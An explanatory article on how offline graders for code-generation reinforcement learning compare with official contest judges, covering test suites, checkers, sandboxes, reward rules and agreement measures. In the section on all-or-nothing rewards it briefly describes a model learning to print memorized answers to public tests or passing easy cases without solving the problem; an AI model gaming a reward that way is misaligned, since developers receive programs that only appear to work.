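# Offline evaluators for code-generation reinforcement learning and their agreement with official contest verdicts

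## How contests judge programs and how training uses the result

In a programming contest, participants submit programs to solve a given problem. An automatic system, the judge, runs each program on inputs that the participants cannot see and returns a verdict such as accepted, wrong answer or time limit exceeded. Developers of large language models use a similar process for training, in which the model writes a program, a grader runs it, and the model receives a reward if the program works. They usually replace the contest's judge with an offline evaluator, a local grader that has its own tests, output-checking code and machines. They want its verdict on each program to match the official verdict, which is the one the contest's judge would have given.

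### A submission's path through the judge

*SAC '22 Code Challenge 5 Junior P4* is a small problem from DMOJ, a public judging site. A student has to take N courses, some of which have other courses as prerequisites, and the program must print an order that respects all of them. This task is called topological sorting. There can be up to 200,000 courses and 200,000 prerequisites in total. The program gets one second (1.5 in Java) and 256 megabytes of memory. A valid order is guaranteed to exist, and any valid order is correct. For example, if there are four courses, courses 2 and 3 both require course 1, and course 4 requires courses 2 and 3, then 1 2 3 4 and 1 3 2 4 are both correct.

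Kattis' *How judging is done* describes what happens to a submitted program. Kattis is a judging system used for regional rounds of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). The judge first compiles the source code. If that works, it runs the program on the first hidden test and monitors whether it stays within limits on time, memory and amount of output. The judge checks the output only after the program has finished within those limits. If the output is right, the judge starts the program afresh on the next test, and it stops at the first failure. Each verdict corresponds to a point where this sequence can end.

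| Verdict | What happened | An example in the course problem |
|---|---|---|
| Compile error | The source code does not compile | A missing semicolon in C++ |
| Run time error | The program crashed or ended with an error code | An array with room for 1,000 courses, on a test with 200,000 |
| Time limit exceeded | The program ran too long on one test | Rescanning the whole list of courses after every choice |
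| Memory limit exceeded | The program asked for too much memory | A table with a cell for every pair of courses, 40 billion cells at full size |
| Output limit exceeded | The program printed far more than the judge expects | A loop that prints course 1 forever |
| Wrong answer | The program finished in time with an incorrect output | The order 2 1 3 4, with course 2 ahead of its prerequisite |
| Accepted | The program passed every test | A valid order each time |

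The time limit applies to each test separately. In Kattis's example, with a limit of two seconds, a program that takes 1.94, 1.28 and 1.74 seconds on three tests is fast enough, although its total is almost five seconds. A program that takes 0.01, 2.04 and 0.74 seconds is too slow because its second test exceeds the limit. Kattis counts processor time, so splitting the work across threads doesn't help a program meet the limit. Because judging stops at the first failure, the verdict covers only that failure. A program with a wrong answer on test 3 might also have been too slow on test 9.

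Problem setters choose the time limit by timing their own solutions on a particular machine. By default, Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a specification for sharing contest problems, requires the limit to be at least twice the running time of the slowest solution that should pass, rounded up to a whole second. If the setters also supply a solution that should be too slow, it must take at least one and a half times the limit. For example, if the slowest good solution takes 0.4 seconds, the limit is one second and the slow solution must take at least 1.5 seconds.

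A page from CSES's *Aalto Competitive Programming 2024* (2024) shows a full run of an accepted C++ program on the 17 tests for a similar task, "Course Schedule". Eight tests took 0.00 seconds, and the other nine took between 0.17 and 0.33 seconds. Presumably the fast tests are small cases that check the program's logic, while the slower ones make the algorithm do more work.

Acceptance does not prove that a program is correct. Kattis says an accepted program solved the problem "as far as we could tell". *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a ByteDance dataset of contest problems, includes a program that passes all the official tests for a problem on Codeforces, a large contest site, but outputs 2 on an input where the correct answer is 3. The official verdict is still the usual standard for judging an offline evaluator, because contestants compete for it and the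 records of past contests contain it.

### The parts of an offline evaluator

Contest organizers have more than the problem statement. The Kattis specification requires every problem to include at least one secret test, a solution that passes, and a program that checks the test inputs. A developer outside the contest typically has the statement and a collection of old submissions, and has to rebuild the rest.

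The core of the evaluator is its test suite, the inputs on which it runs each program, with expected outputs where the problem needs them. For the course problem, a person could write small inputs by hand, such as a single course or the four courses above, but an input with 200,000 courses comes from a generator, a program that produces test inputs. One simple generator shuffles the courses into a hidden order and picks each course's prerequisites only from courses earlier in that order, which ensures that at least one valid order exists. Wang and colleagues had a language model write the generators for their dataset, along with about 20 commands per problem that vary the size and shape of the input.

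A generator that picks prerequisites at random will eventually create a cycle, such as course 1 requiring course 2 and course 2 requiring course 1, which no order can satisfy. The problem statement rules out cycles, so a correct program may crash on this input or print a list with courses missing. Problem setters catch such inputs with a validator, a program that checks whether a test input meets the problem's stated constraints. Here it would check the bounds on N and on the number of prerequisites, then look for cycles. In his introduction to testlib, a library for writing validators, Mike Mirzayanov advises making them as strict as possible, so that they reject even stray spaces and leading zeros.

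To get the expected outputs, the developer runs a reference solution, a program that the official judge has accepted, on each input and stores what it prints. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) searches for inputs on which faulty programs fail. Its language model proposes only the inputs, and a verified solution computes the expected outputs, because the model might make them up.

A correct solution to the course problem may not match the stored answer. The reference solution prints one order, but there may be many others. For example, ten courses with no prerequisites have 3,628,800 valid orders. Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have more than one right answer. Such problems need a checker, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. A guide for problem setters by the Codeforces user Zlobober describes a convention in which the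 checker reads the test input, the contestant's output and the jury's answer. A checker for the course problem would confirm that the output lists every course from 1 to N exactly once and that each prerequisite comes before the course that needs it. It can ignore the jury's order. If a problem asks for the best answer, such as the longest path, the checker has to compare the contestant's answer with the jury's. Zlobober's guide reserves the verdict "fail" for cases in which the contestant found a better answer than the jury.

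Even when a problem has a single right answer, a character-by-character comparison can reject a correct program. Two correct programs may round the same decimal number differently or end their output with different numbers of blank lines.

The last component is the sandbox, an isolated environment that compiles and runs the programs under time and memory limits. Model training requires a large one, and Wang and colleagues describe a cluster of 25,000 processor cores. Of these, 17,000 are divided among 8,500 execution units, each of which runs one program on one input at a time. Each unit has two cores to itself so that neighboring jobs do not disturb the timing. The other 8,000 cores serve units that send out the inputs, collect the outputs and run the checker. The team reports that grading takes about as much computation as updating the model.

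### From verdict to reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The model being trained, called the policy, is best seen as a distribution over programs, because given the same problem twice, it will usually write two different programs, and one may be right and the other wrong. Each attempt is called a rollout. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which every training step takes 16 problems and generates 32 rollouts for each, for a total of 512 programs to grade. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, whether it failed to compile, gave a wrong answer or ran out of time.

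An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make programs with above-average rewards for their problem more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose 8 of the 32 attempts at the course problem pass, and most of those 8 keep a queue of courses whose prerequisites are already done. After the update, the policy is slightly more likely to write such a queue, and the next batch begins. The update uses one number per program and no information about which test failed or why.

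Other teams use nearly the same rule. Wang and colleagues give +1 for passing everything and −1 otherwise. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a model in several stages, gives 1 if a program passes all the tests selected for it and 0 if not. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) gives 1 for full credit and nothing for a partial score, even though some contests award people partial scores. In the course problem, for example, DMOJ gives 40% of the points for handling at most ten courses. A program could earn those points by trying every possible order, but it would get no reward under the training rule.

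One reason for using all-or-nothing rewards is that contests judge programs the same way. According to ICPC's *Information for Contestants*, a program must pass all test files to be accepted. Partial credit would also reward programs that do not solve the problem. For example, a program that reads only the first line of its input and prints the numbers from 1 to N passes every test in which that order happens to be valid. If the reward were the share of tests passed, the policy would get some credit for writing it. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* similarly says that all-or-nothing rewards keep DeepCoder, an open coding model, from learning to print memorized answers to public tests or to handle a few simple cases without solving the core of the problem.

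Under the strict rule, a program with one small mistake gets no more reward than one that does not compile. On a hard problem, all 32 attempts may get no reward, so the update has no basis for favoring one attempt over another. Some researchers give partial credit for these reasons.

The rule also makes each test decisive. The smallest version of the CodeContests+ test suites has 25 tests per problem on average. A single defective test can deny the reward to every correct program, even if the others all work. A wrong program receives the full reward if no test triggers its fault.

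### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance occurs when the offline evaluator accepts a program that the official judge rejects. For example, a program for the course problem might scan the list from the top, take the first course whose prerequisites are done, and start again from the top. Its answers are always right, but if each course requires the next one in the list, the program has to scan almost to the end to find its first course, and nearly as far for the second. With 200,000 courses, this takes about 20 billion steps, far too many for one second. With 1,000 courses, it takes half a million steps, which take no noticeable time. If the offline test suite stops at 1,000 courses and the official one does not, the program earns full reward even though the official verdict would have been time limit exceeded.

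In a false rejection, the offline evaluator rejects a program that the official judge accepts. Suppose the developer has written no checker for the course problem and compares each output with the reference solution's stored output. If the stored output is 1 2 3 4 and a rollout prints 1 3 2 4, which is also valid, the evaluator reports a wrong answer. Training then makes the policy less likely to write that correct program.

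Early in their work on DeepCoder, Luo, Tan and colleagues found that several popular datasets contained problems with flawed or missing tests, which produced misleading rewards and destabilized training. They then kept only the problems whose official solution passes all the tests. This filter would remove a problem whose test inputs make the official solution crash, but it would not have caught either of the errors above. The official solution to the course problem passes a suite that stops at 1,000 courses, and if the stored outputs came from that same solution, it also passes a plain text comparison.

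The reward in training is the offline verdict, but the goal is a program that the official judge would accept. Training therefore improves official verdicts only to the extent that the two agree on the programs the policy writes. Developers have to determine how closely they agree, usually without being able to submit programs to the official judge.

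## Why training does not submit programs to official judges

None of the training runs described above sends every rollout to the contest's official judge and rewards the policy for each accepted program, though this would be the simplest way to make rewards agree with official verdicts. The judge can't practically return a verdict for every rollout, the sites that run judges try to keep bots out, and most of these sites keep their tests secret.

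### How many verdicts a run needs

The run that Zhang and colleagues describe produces 512 programs per step, so a thousand steps would need 512,000 verdicts. The smaller of the two models in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* trained on 64 problems per step with 16 rollouts for each, or 1,024 programs. Its developers kept the version from step 39, by which point the run had produced almost 40,000 programs.

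The verdicts also have to arrive in time. Each reward is measured relative to the average for its problem, so one late verdict can hold up all 32 of that problem's rollouts. Zhang and colleagues let the policy learn from programs written by a version one step older, which gives the grader more time. If verdicts took longer than that, the processors would sit idle or the policy would learn from programs it no longer tends to write.

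He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, a method for generating tests, do not use official verdicts as rewards because they consider them far too slow for training, though suitable for checking the quality of tests. How much the delay matters depends on the training run. When responses average about 100,000 tokens, a step takes Zhang and colleagues roughly four hours on 256 A100 processors. To keep up, a judge would need to return one verdict every 28 seconds, or about 3,000 a day. A large contest site might manage that for one run if it allowed the submissions, but developers make many runs, and shorter responses make each step faster.

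### What the sites allow

Codeforces' rules don't directly address whether a training system may submit programs to the site's judge. Mike Mirzayanov, the site's founder, posted the formal contest rules more than a decade ago, and they address human contestants. Contestants may submit repeatedly, and anyone who deliberately tries to destabilize the judge may be disqualified, but the rules don't mention automated submission. Mirzayanov's *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024) bars contestants from having a model solve problems for them during contests but lets people use AI freely for practice outside contests. Submitting an AI-written program to an old problem therefore doesn't break that rule.

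It is less clear whether scripts may submit programs. AliRagab313 reported in *How VJudge Works* (2024) that Codeforces' official API has no function for submitting them. In March 2026, another user, Goldenglow1427, asked in *Command Line Submit Scripts* whether submitting from the command line could lead to a ban. There also seems to be a daily limit. A commenter put it at 250 submissions in a discussion nonrice started about VJudge, a site that passes submissions on to other judges. If that is right, one account would need just over two days to submit the 512 programs from a single training step, and more than five and a half years for a thousand steps.

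A developer could spread submissions over many accounts, but Codeforces is already fighting bot accounts. In a 2025 post, Mirzayanov wrote that he doesn't allow bots to scrape users' submissions to train models. He said bots seemed to cause more than half of the site's outages, and that he had just spent several hours banning several thousand bots that had registered for a contest. Some bots get past the site's human-verification checks.

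Complaints continued in November 2025, when RDFZchenyy, in *PLEASE BAN THE BOT* (2025), described a judging queue full of accounts with names of ten random characters and said a verdict had taken about five minutes the previous Saturday night. Later that month, ink65536, in *New bot types on CF* (2025), reported that one account had made more than 60 submissions in 20 minutes. In May 2026, sc3developer, in *This is fine* (2026), reported that hundreds of accounts with no contest rating were submitting AI-generated code and clogging the queue again. Another user, Hoks_, accused large companies of doing this to train models. Nobody in these discussions proved the accusation, but people who wanted to practice had to wait regardless of who owned the accounts.

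In *Regarding Judge Queue Delays and Future Measures*, the Japanese contest site AtCoder also reported several days of automated submissions that exceeded the capacity of its permanent judging machines. AtCoder provides enough machines for contests but can't afford to keep that many at other times. Submitters kept getting around account suspensions, so AtCoder decided to require a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots, for submissions outside its rated contests.

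One commenter on Hoks_'s post suggested that Codeforces charge AI companies for judging, for example a dollar for 20 submissions, and run their programs only when no ordinary user was waiting. At that price, 512,000 verdicts would cost $25,600, which is little for a training run that occupies hundreds of processors. The commenter knew of no judge that offered such a service. Another commenter doubted that companies would pay while they could submit for free.

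### Why developers can't just copy the tests

Developers who can't send programs to the official tests may not be able to get copies of those tests either. For most of the problems that He and colleagues studied, the human-written tests are proprietary and impossible to scrape.

The test data a site does show may be incomplete. Hort and Moonen's *Codehacks* collected test inputs that Codeforces contestants had written to break one another's programs. Codeforces' API shortens long inputs by replacing part of them with an ellipsis, which made 104,765 of the 393,382 inputs unusable, more than a quarter. The lost inputs were the long ones, which are often needed to expose slow programs. In the course problem from the previous section, the test with 200,000 courses would be among the first lost.

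Hort and Moonen also wanted the programs that had failed on these inputs, but Codeforces uses its robots.txt file to tell crawlers not to visit submission pages. The researchers searched an older public dataset instead and found only 2,196 of the programs.

A minority of competitions, including the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), publish their tests, according to *AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of problems from major competitions. Developers can run these official inputs locally as often as needed, but the checker, time limits and machines still have to work as they did in the contest.

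*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* gathered 22,000 problems from online platforms and 16 families of competitions, along with any available official tests. For each problem, it required known correct solutions to earn the expected score and known wrong ones to fail. It also ran programs written by a language model, which exposed faults such as missing files and incompatible compilers. For reinforcement learning, it identified 4,000 problems with reliable tests that could be run, then dropped 781 of them because grading consistently took more than 300 seconds when the tests ran one after another.

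### Evaluations that do use the official judge

Measuring a finished model takes far fewer verdicts than training one. *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark of 387 problems, tested 33 models by submitting their programs directly to Codeforces. If each model tried each problem once, the benchmark would need 12,771 submissions, about as many as 25 steps of Zhang and colleagues' training run would require.

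In return, the developers get the hidden tests and the official checkers and machines without having to rebuild them. They can also rate models on the same scale as human contestants. The tests are usually good, too. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a benchmark of 584 problems, that contest hosts typically have a coordinator and at least two expert testers try faulty and slow programs against the tests until none that they know of passes.

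The official judge also handles problems that are awkward to grade locally. In an interactive problem, the program exchanges messages with the judge while it runs, so a file of inputs isn't enough to test it. LiveCodeBench Pro has 21 interactive problems. By contrast, when OpenAI simulated Codeforces contests on its own machines for *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), it left out a contest because one interactive problem was inconvenient to grade.

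AetherCode uses its own test suite and criticizes CodeElo and LiveCodeBench Pro for relying on Codeforces' judge. It argues that such benchmarks risk breaking the site's rules, because Codeforces prohibits crawlers on its judging interface, and that limits on submission frequency hinder experiments. The first objection is consistent with Mirzayanov's hostility to bots, although the formal contest rules have no clause about them. The second matters more for training than for benchmarks, because a training run needs its next 512 verdicts before it can continue, while a benchmark can wait a week for results.

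A model can also be tested once under official conditions, as a contestant is. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* reports such a test during the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The paper's larger model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, attempted the same problems as the contestants before their public release. It used the contestants' submission platform and kept to their limits, which were two five-hour sessions, no internet access, and 50 submissions per problem, with at most one a minute. The system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27 and a gold medal required 361.12. The conditions weren't equal in every respect, because the IOI didn't supervise the run or include it in the official rankings, and the system used up to 760 GB300 processors.

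Six problems with 50 submissions each allow 300 submissions, fewer than a single step of Zhang and colleagues' run would require, so the system had to choose carefully what to submit. For each problem, it generated up to 200 programs in each of four rounds and up to 1,000 in a fifth, and submitted ten per round. The model used the judge's scores for each subtask, a part of the problem with its own input limits, to improve its next attempts.

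In the last round, the team chose the ten programs with what was in effect a small offline evaluator. The model wrote 50 generators and validators for each problem. The system used them to produce 100 valid inputs, ran all the candidate programs on these inputs, and ranked the programs with a scoring script that the model had also written. The team did most of the selection locally, even though the official judge was available. Training can't limit submissions in the same way, because every rollout in the update needs a reward.

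Developers can still use a few official verdicts to check their local grader. OpenAI's team ran all the tests for each Codeforces problem locally, submitted solutions to the hardest problems by hand, and concluded that its test environment closely matched the official one. ByteDance's April 2025 report on its Seed1.5-Thinking model similarly claims a "strong correlation" between its offline evaluator and official verdicts, but gives no figure.

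### Officially accepted programs can be wrong

Official judges also make mistakes, although the discussion so far treats their verdicts as correct. Codeforces lets contestants look for some of these mistakes during standard contests. The site first judges programs on a small set of tests called pretests. A contestant whose program passes can give up the right to resubmit it in exchange for reading rivals' programs for the same problem. The contestant can then attempt a hack by proposing an input that should break one of those programs. Codeforces runs a validator on the input. If the input is valid and the rival's program fails on it, the hacker gains 100 points. The hacker loses 50 points for an unsuccessful hack.

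In the course problem, a chain of 200,000 courses would be a successful hack against the program that rescans the list after every choice, if the pretests had been too small to make that program fail.

Hort and Moonen counted about a million attempted hacks, of which 393,382 succeeded. Around three quarters of the successful hacks made the program give a wrong answer, and most of the others made it exceed its time limit. Removing hacks with shortened inputs left 288,617 hacks for 5,578 problems.

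The number of successful hacks on Codeforces doesn't show how many wrong programs end up accepted. In a standard round, a hacked program has passed only the pretests. After the contest, Codeforces runs the remaining programs on a larger main set of tests, which might have caught many of the same errors. Describing hacks as errors that the standard tests failed to cover therefore overstates the problem with final verdicts.

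A study of AtCoder by Liu and colleagues, which Hort and Moonen cite, bears more directly on final verdicts. Liu and colleagues ran 541,552 accepted programs for 939 problems on additional, randomly generated tests. For 43.1% of the problems, they found at least one accepted program that was wrong. The share of programs that were wrong could be much lower, since each problem had an average of 577 accepted programs.

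The judge can also err because of a bug in its own code. A commenter on Mirzayanov's 2025 post described a hack that should have succeeded but failed because of a bug in the interactor, the program that exchanges messages with a contestant's program in an interactive problem. The hacker lost 50 points instead of gaining 100. Mirzayanov replied to complaints about the incident that the team had investigated it and reversed rating changes where needed, and that mistakes in problems happen and always will. Codeforces' rules also list a verdict, "denial of judgement", for programs that the system couldn't run, perhaps because of a judging error. A record of past verdicts may therefore contain some that don't show whether the program was correct.

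Official acceptance and correctness are different properties, and an offline evaluator can predict one well and the other badly. Suppose a developer adds successful hacks to a test suite, and the suite then rejects a program that the official judge accepted. By the definition used here, this is a false rejection. But if the program gives a wrong answer on a valid input, the rejection was correct, and rewarding the program would have reinforced the mistake during training. An evaluator with exactly the official tests would have rewarded it.

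## What it means for an offline evaluator to track official verdicts

ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) briefly describes how the company graded programs during training. The team took most of its problems from well-known programming contests and kept only those with a clear description, a set of unit tests and a checker script. The tests check whether a program works, while the checker script handles details such as output formatting and edge cases. ByteDance built its own sandbox to run the programs. The team used an offline evaluator instead of submitting programs to the official platforms in real time, and observed "a strong correlation between offline evaluation results and official verdicts".

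The passage omits the correlation coefficient, how many programs the team compared, who or what wrote them, and how hard the problems were. The team may have correlated verdicts on single programs, the share of programs that pass on each problem, or the overall scores of several models, but the passage leaves this unclear. An evaluator can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another.

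ByteDance was more precise about mathematics. The same report gives accuracy figures for two AI verifiers that decide whether a model's answer matches the reference answer. The team tested them on 456 human-labeled samples, chosen from cases that the simpler verifier couldn't handle stably. The simpler verifier was right 82.7% of the time, and one that reasons before deciding was right 99.3% of the time. On training examples, the simpler verifier's accuracy was above 98%, so its accuracy depended heavily on the sample. The same could be true of the code evaluator.

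The choice of sandbox may also affect scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, the results table lists scores from ByteDance's internal sandbox of 46.2% for DeepSeek R1 and 44.5% for o3-mini, compared with reported scores of 49.2% and 49.3%. A footnote attributes such differences to inconsistencies in the testing environment. Contest programs are simpler to run than software repositories, so the gap may be smaller for them, but ByteDance gives no comparable figures.

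### What other developers report

Other laboratories have since described their graders, mostly by listing the checks they ran on the tests. *MAI-Thinking-1*, published by Microsoft AI in June 2026, describes collecting 160,000 competitive coding problems with time and memory limits and verifying that reference solutions pass all the tests. It also describes grading LiveCodeBench, a public coding benchmark, with limits it calls similar to those of real competitions. Neither description gives a rate of agreement with official verdicts.

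*MiMo* (2025), which describes a reasoning model, likewise reports dropping problems whose known solution failed any test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes checks that problems had a minimum number of tests and that the scripts for comparing outputs fit the problem statements. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) addresses both false rejections and false acceptances. It reports removing problems that need a special checker to limit false rejections. It also describes its tests for tricky and extreme inputs as "eliminating" false acceptances, but gives no measured rate with that claim. ByteDance's later *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) describes an evaluation on five ICPC contests with tests and limits "consistent with the official competitions", though the grader's verdicts could still differ from the official ones.

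As with the filter that DeepCoder's developers used, a passing reference solution doesn't show that the tests catch wrong programs. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), a study of graders for software repairs, mentions a stronger check that requires a known correct repair to pass and an empty repair, which changes nothing, to fail. This still tries only one wrong program per task, probably the easiest one to catch.

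*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) checked its software tasks for both kinds of error. One AI agent attempted each task four times, and another audited the results, flagging passing attempts that it judged wrong and failing attempts that it judged right. The audit used the second agent's opinion in place of an official verdict, and the description of the audit omits how often that agent disagreed with the tests.

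Researchers who publish test suites are more likely to give rates. Wang et al. report the TPR and TNR of each problem in their dataset. He et al. report precision and recall, and they got the official verdicts by submitting model-written programs to Codeforces by hand. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2025) presents a system in which language models write tests and new problems, and reports overall agreement and both error rates with 95% confidence intervals. Comparing these papers requires knowing how the measures relate.

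### Six measures from four counts

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs, and the official judge would accept 100 of them. An offline evaluator with a TPR of 0.98 and a TNR of 0.95 would accept 98 of those 100 and reject 855 of the other 900.

| | Officially accepted | Officially rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted offline | a = 98 | b = 45 | 143 |
| Rejected offline | c = 2 | d = 855 | 857 |
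| Total | 100 | 900 | n = 1,000 |

The 45 programs in cell b are the false acceptances, and the 2 in cell c are the false rejections. The table doesn't distinguish between reasons for rejection, which don't affect the reward.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| TPR (recall) | a / (a + c) | 0.98 |
| TNR | d / (b + d) | 0.95 |
| Precision | a / (a + b) | 0.685 |
| Raw agreement | (a + d) / n | 0.953 |
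| Phi coefficient | (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | (A − E) / (1 − E), where A is raw agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance | 0.78 |

Raw agreement, which Zhou and colleagues call consistency, is easy to misread. The 95.3% in the example is only 5.3 points higher than the agreement with the official judge that a grader would reach by rejecting every program without running it, which is 90%.

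Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the graders' agreement with the agreement expected if their verdicts were unrelated. In the example, the official judge accepts 10% of the programs and the offline evaluator accepts 14.3%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept a program 1.4% of the time (0.10 × 0.143) and both would reject it 77.1% of the time (0.90 × 0.857), so they would agree on 78.6% of programs. The evaluator's actual agreement is 16.7 percentage points higher, out of a possible 21.4, which gives a kappa of 0.78. The grader that rejects everything has a kappa of 0 because it agrees with the judge no more often than expected by chance.

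The correction can be large. In *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of AI-written code repairs, two AI audits of the study's test contracts agreed on 91% of the items, but kappa was only 0.73. Solving the formula for E shows that the audits would have agreed by chance on about two thirds of the items.

The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation coefficient, calculated with 1 for each accepted program and 0 for each rejected one. It equals 1 when the two graders always agree, 0 when their verdicts are unrelated and −1 when they always disagree. Phi is the most literal reading of the claim by ByteDance's team if the team meant a correlation between verdicts on single programs, and many people would call 0.80 a strong correlation.

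Yet 45 of the 143 programs that earn a reward in the example, or 31%, are wrong. The TNR is still 0.95 because it is calculated over all 900 wrong programs, and those 45 are only 5% of them. The "false positive rate" reported in papers is usually this 5%, which is 1 − TNR.

Phi and kappa are also undefined when both graders give every rollout the same verdict. If all 32 rollouts on a hard problem are wrong and the evaluator rejects all 32, the evaluator and the official judge agree perfectly, but both formulas give zero divided by zero. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a study of AI judges, records a kappa of 0 in such cases. Averaging kappa over problems with this convention counts perfect agreement on the hardest problems as no better than chance.

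### How the share of correct programs changes the result

The 31% depends on how many of the policy's programs are correct. Let p be that share. Out of n programs, pn are correct, and the evaluator accepts p × TPR × n of them. The other (1 − p)n are wrong, and it accepts (1 − p) × (1 − TNR) × n of those. Precision is the first group divided by both groups together:

precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)]

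It is easier to see what is going on with odds. Among the rewarded programs, the ratio of correct to wrong ones is

[p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / (1 − TNR)]

The first factor depends only on the policy and the problems, and the second only on the evaluator's error rates. In the example, the second factor is 0.98 / 0.05, or 19.6. The policy writes one correct program for every nine wrong ones, so the odds that a rewarded program is correct are 19.6 / 9, or about 2.2 to 1. With these error rates, most rewarded programs are wrong when fewer than about 4.9% of the programs the policy writes are correct.

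The table below keeps the TPR at 0.98 and the TNR at 0.95 and changes only the share of correct programs.

| Share correct | Raw agreement | Phi | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.0% | 0.39 | 0.27 | 17% |
| 10% | 95.3% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 69% |
| 30% | 95.9% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 89% |
| 50% | 96.5% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 95% |

Raw agreement barely changes, while precision rises from 17% to 95%. Phi and kappa do change, but they can't be compared between studies with different shares of correct programs. Two equally good evaluators can have a phi of 0.93 on a balanced sample and 0.39 on very hard problems, so the difficulty of ByteDance's problems matters.

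Difficulty also varies within a single training step. If the evaluator's error rates are the same for every problem, about 98% of the rewarded programs are correct on a problem where the policy gets 24 of 32 rollouts right. On a problem where it gets only one right, the evaluator rewards, on average, roughly one correct program and 1.5 wrong ones. An average over the whole step would hide the second case, although developers often most want the policy to learn from hard problems.

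When few programs are correct, precision depends mainly on the TNR. With 10% of programs correct, raising the TNR from 0.95 to 0.99 would raise precision from 68.5% to 91.6%, while a perfect TPR would raise it only to 69.0%. Test suites that meet a high threshold for both rates can therefore still accept many wrong programs. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge code, uses only problems whose test suites have a TPR and a TNR above 0.9. If both rates were 0.9 and a model got 10% of its programs right, half of the accepted programs would be wrong.

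The share of correct programs in a sample can change which of two test suites has higher agreement. On a sample in which half the programs were correct, Zhou and colleagues found 81.0% agreement for He and colleagues' tests and 72.9% for those in CodeContests, an older dataset. The CodeContests tests wrongly accepted fewer of the incorrect programs (7.7%, against 12.1%) but wrongly rejected more of the correct ones (46.3%, against 25.8%). If these rates stayed the same and only 10% of the programs were correct, agreement would be about 88% for CodeContests and 87% for He and colleagues' tests. At these rates, CodeContests would have higher agreement whenever fewer than roughly 18% of the programs were correct.

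### Errors cluster by problem

The calculations so far treat programs as independent, but programs for the same problem share tests. In the course problem, a missing large input or checker would affect many programs in the same way.

Results from Zhou and colleagues show this clustering. They ran 33 model-written programs on each of 720 problems, and their evaluator agreed with the official verdict 98.7% of the time. If the disagreements had been spread randomly across programs, about 65% of the problems would have had none and about 0.1% would have had more than three. Instead, 85.6% had none and 2.9% had more than three.

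A policy trained on such a dataset gets accurate rewards on most problems and consistently inaccurate ones on a few. It may still learn something wrong from those few, because the same error repeats across rollouts. Developers can find and drop these problems using per-problem rates, which Wang and colleagues report, but not using a single rate for the whole dataset.

Clustering also affects scores that allow several attempts. *Seed1.5-Thinking* reports a score of 55.0% on Codeforces problems when one success in eight attempts is enough, and an average of 36.3% for single attempts. Suppose a model never solves a certain problem, and the evaluator accepts 5% of wrong programs. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of eight wrong programs is accepted is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. If the tests catch either all of the model's wrong programs for a problem or none of them, the chance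 is only 5%. The real figure is probably in between, but it can't be calculated from a TNR for single programs alone.

### Scores of whole models

A correlation between models' scores is a different matter again. A model's offline score is the share of its programs that the evaluator accepts, whether rightly or wrongly:

offline score = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR) = (1 − TNR) + p × (TPR + TNR − 1)

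With the same error rates as before, this is 0.05 + 0.93p. Three models with official scores of 10%, 20% and 30% would have offline scores as follows.

| Model | Official score | Offline score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 14.3% | +4.3 points |
| Second | 20% | 23.6% | +3.6 points |
| Third | 30% | 32.9% | +2.9 points |

The points lie on a straight line, so the correlation between official and offline scores is exactly 1. But all the offline scores are too high, and the weakest model's score is inflated the most. The gaps between models shrink from 10 points to 9.3. Above an official score of about 71%, the offline score would be too low, because false rejections would outnumber false acceptances.

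The perfect correlation is no evidence that the evaluator is good. A poor evaluator with a TPR of 0.6 and a TNR of 0.7 would give the three models pass rates of 33%, 36% and 39%, and the correlation would still be 1. On the first model's programs, the evaluator's phi would be only 0.19, and 82% of the programs it rewarded would be wrong. Any evaluator whose TPR and TNR add up to more than 1 ranks the models correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them and there are enough programs to average out chance.

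The condition about equal error rates is the weak point. Suppose one model has an official score of 20%, and the evaluator accepts 5% of its wrong programs, giving it an offline score of 23.6%. Another model has an official score of 22%, but the tests catch its kind of mistakes more often, and the evaluator accepts only 1% of its wrong programs. Its offline score is 22.3%, so the better model ranks second.

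### Which measure fits which use

The most useful figures for rewards are the TPR and TNR on the policy's own programs, broken down by problem, and the precision they imply at the policy's current success rate. Raw agreement is of little use for this purpose, and a correlation between models' scores is of no use. Precision alone isn't enough, because a grader can raise it by rejecting correct programs along with wrong ones. With 10% of programs correct, a TPR of 0.5 and a TNR of 0.99 give a precision of 85%, well above the 69% in the main example, but half of the correct programs go unrewarded.

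A developer who only wants to know which of several models is best can tolerate scores that are too high, as long as the offline evaluator ranks the models in the same order as the official verdicts do. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement by applying the Pearson formula to the models' ranks. The comparison should include models of similar strength, since almost any evaluator will rank a very strong model above a very weak one.

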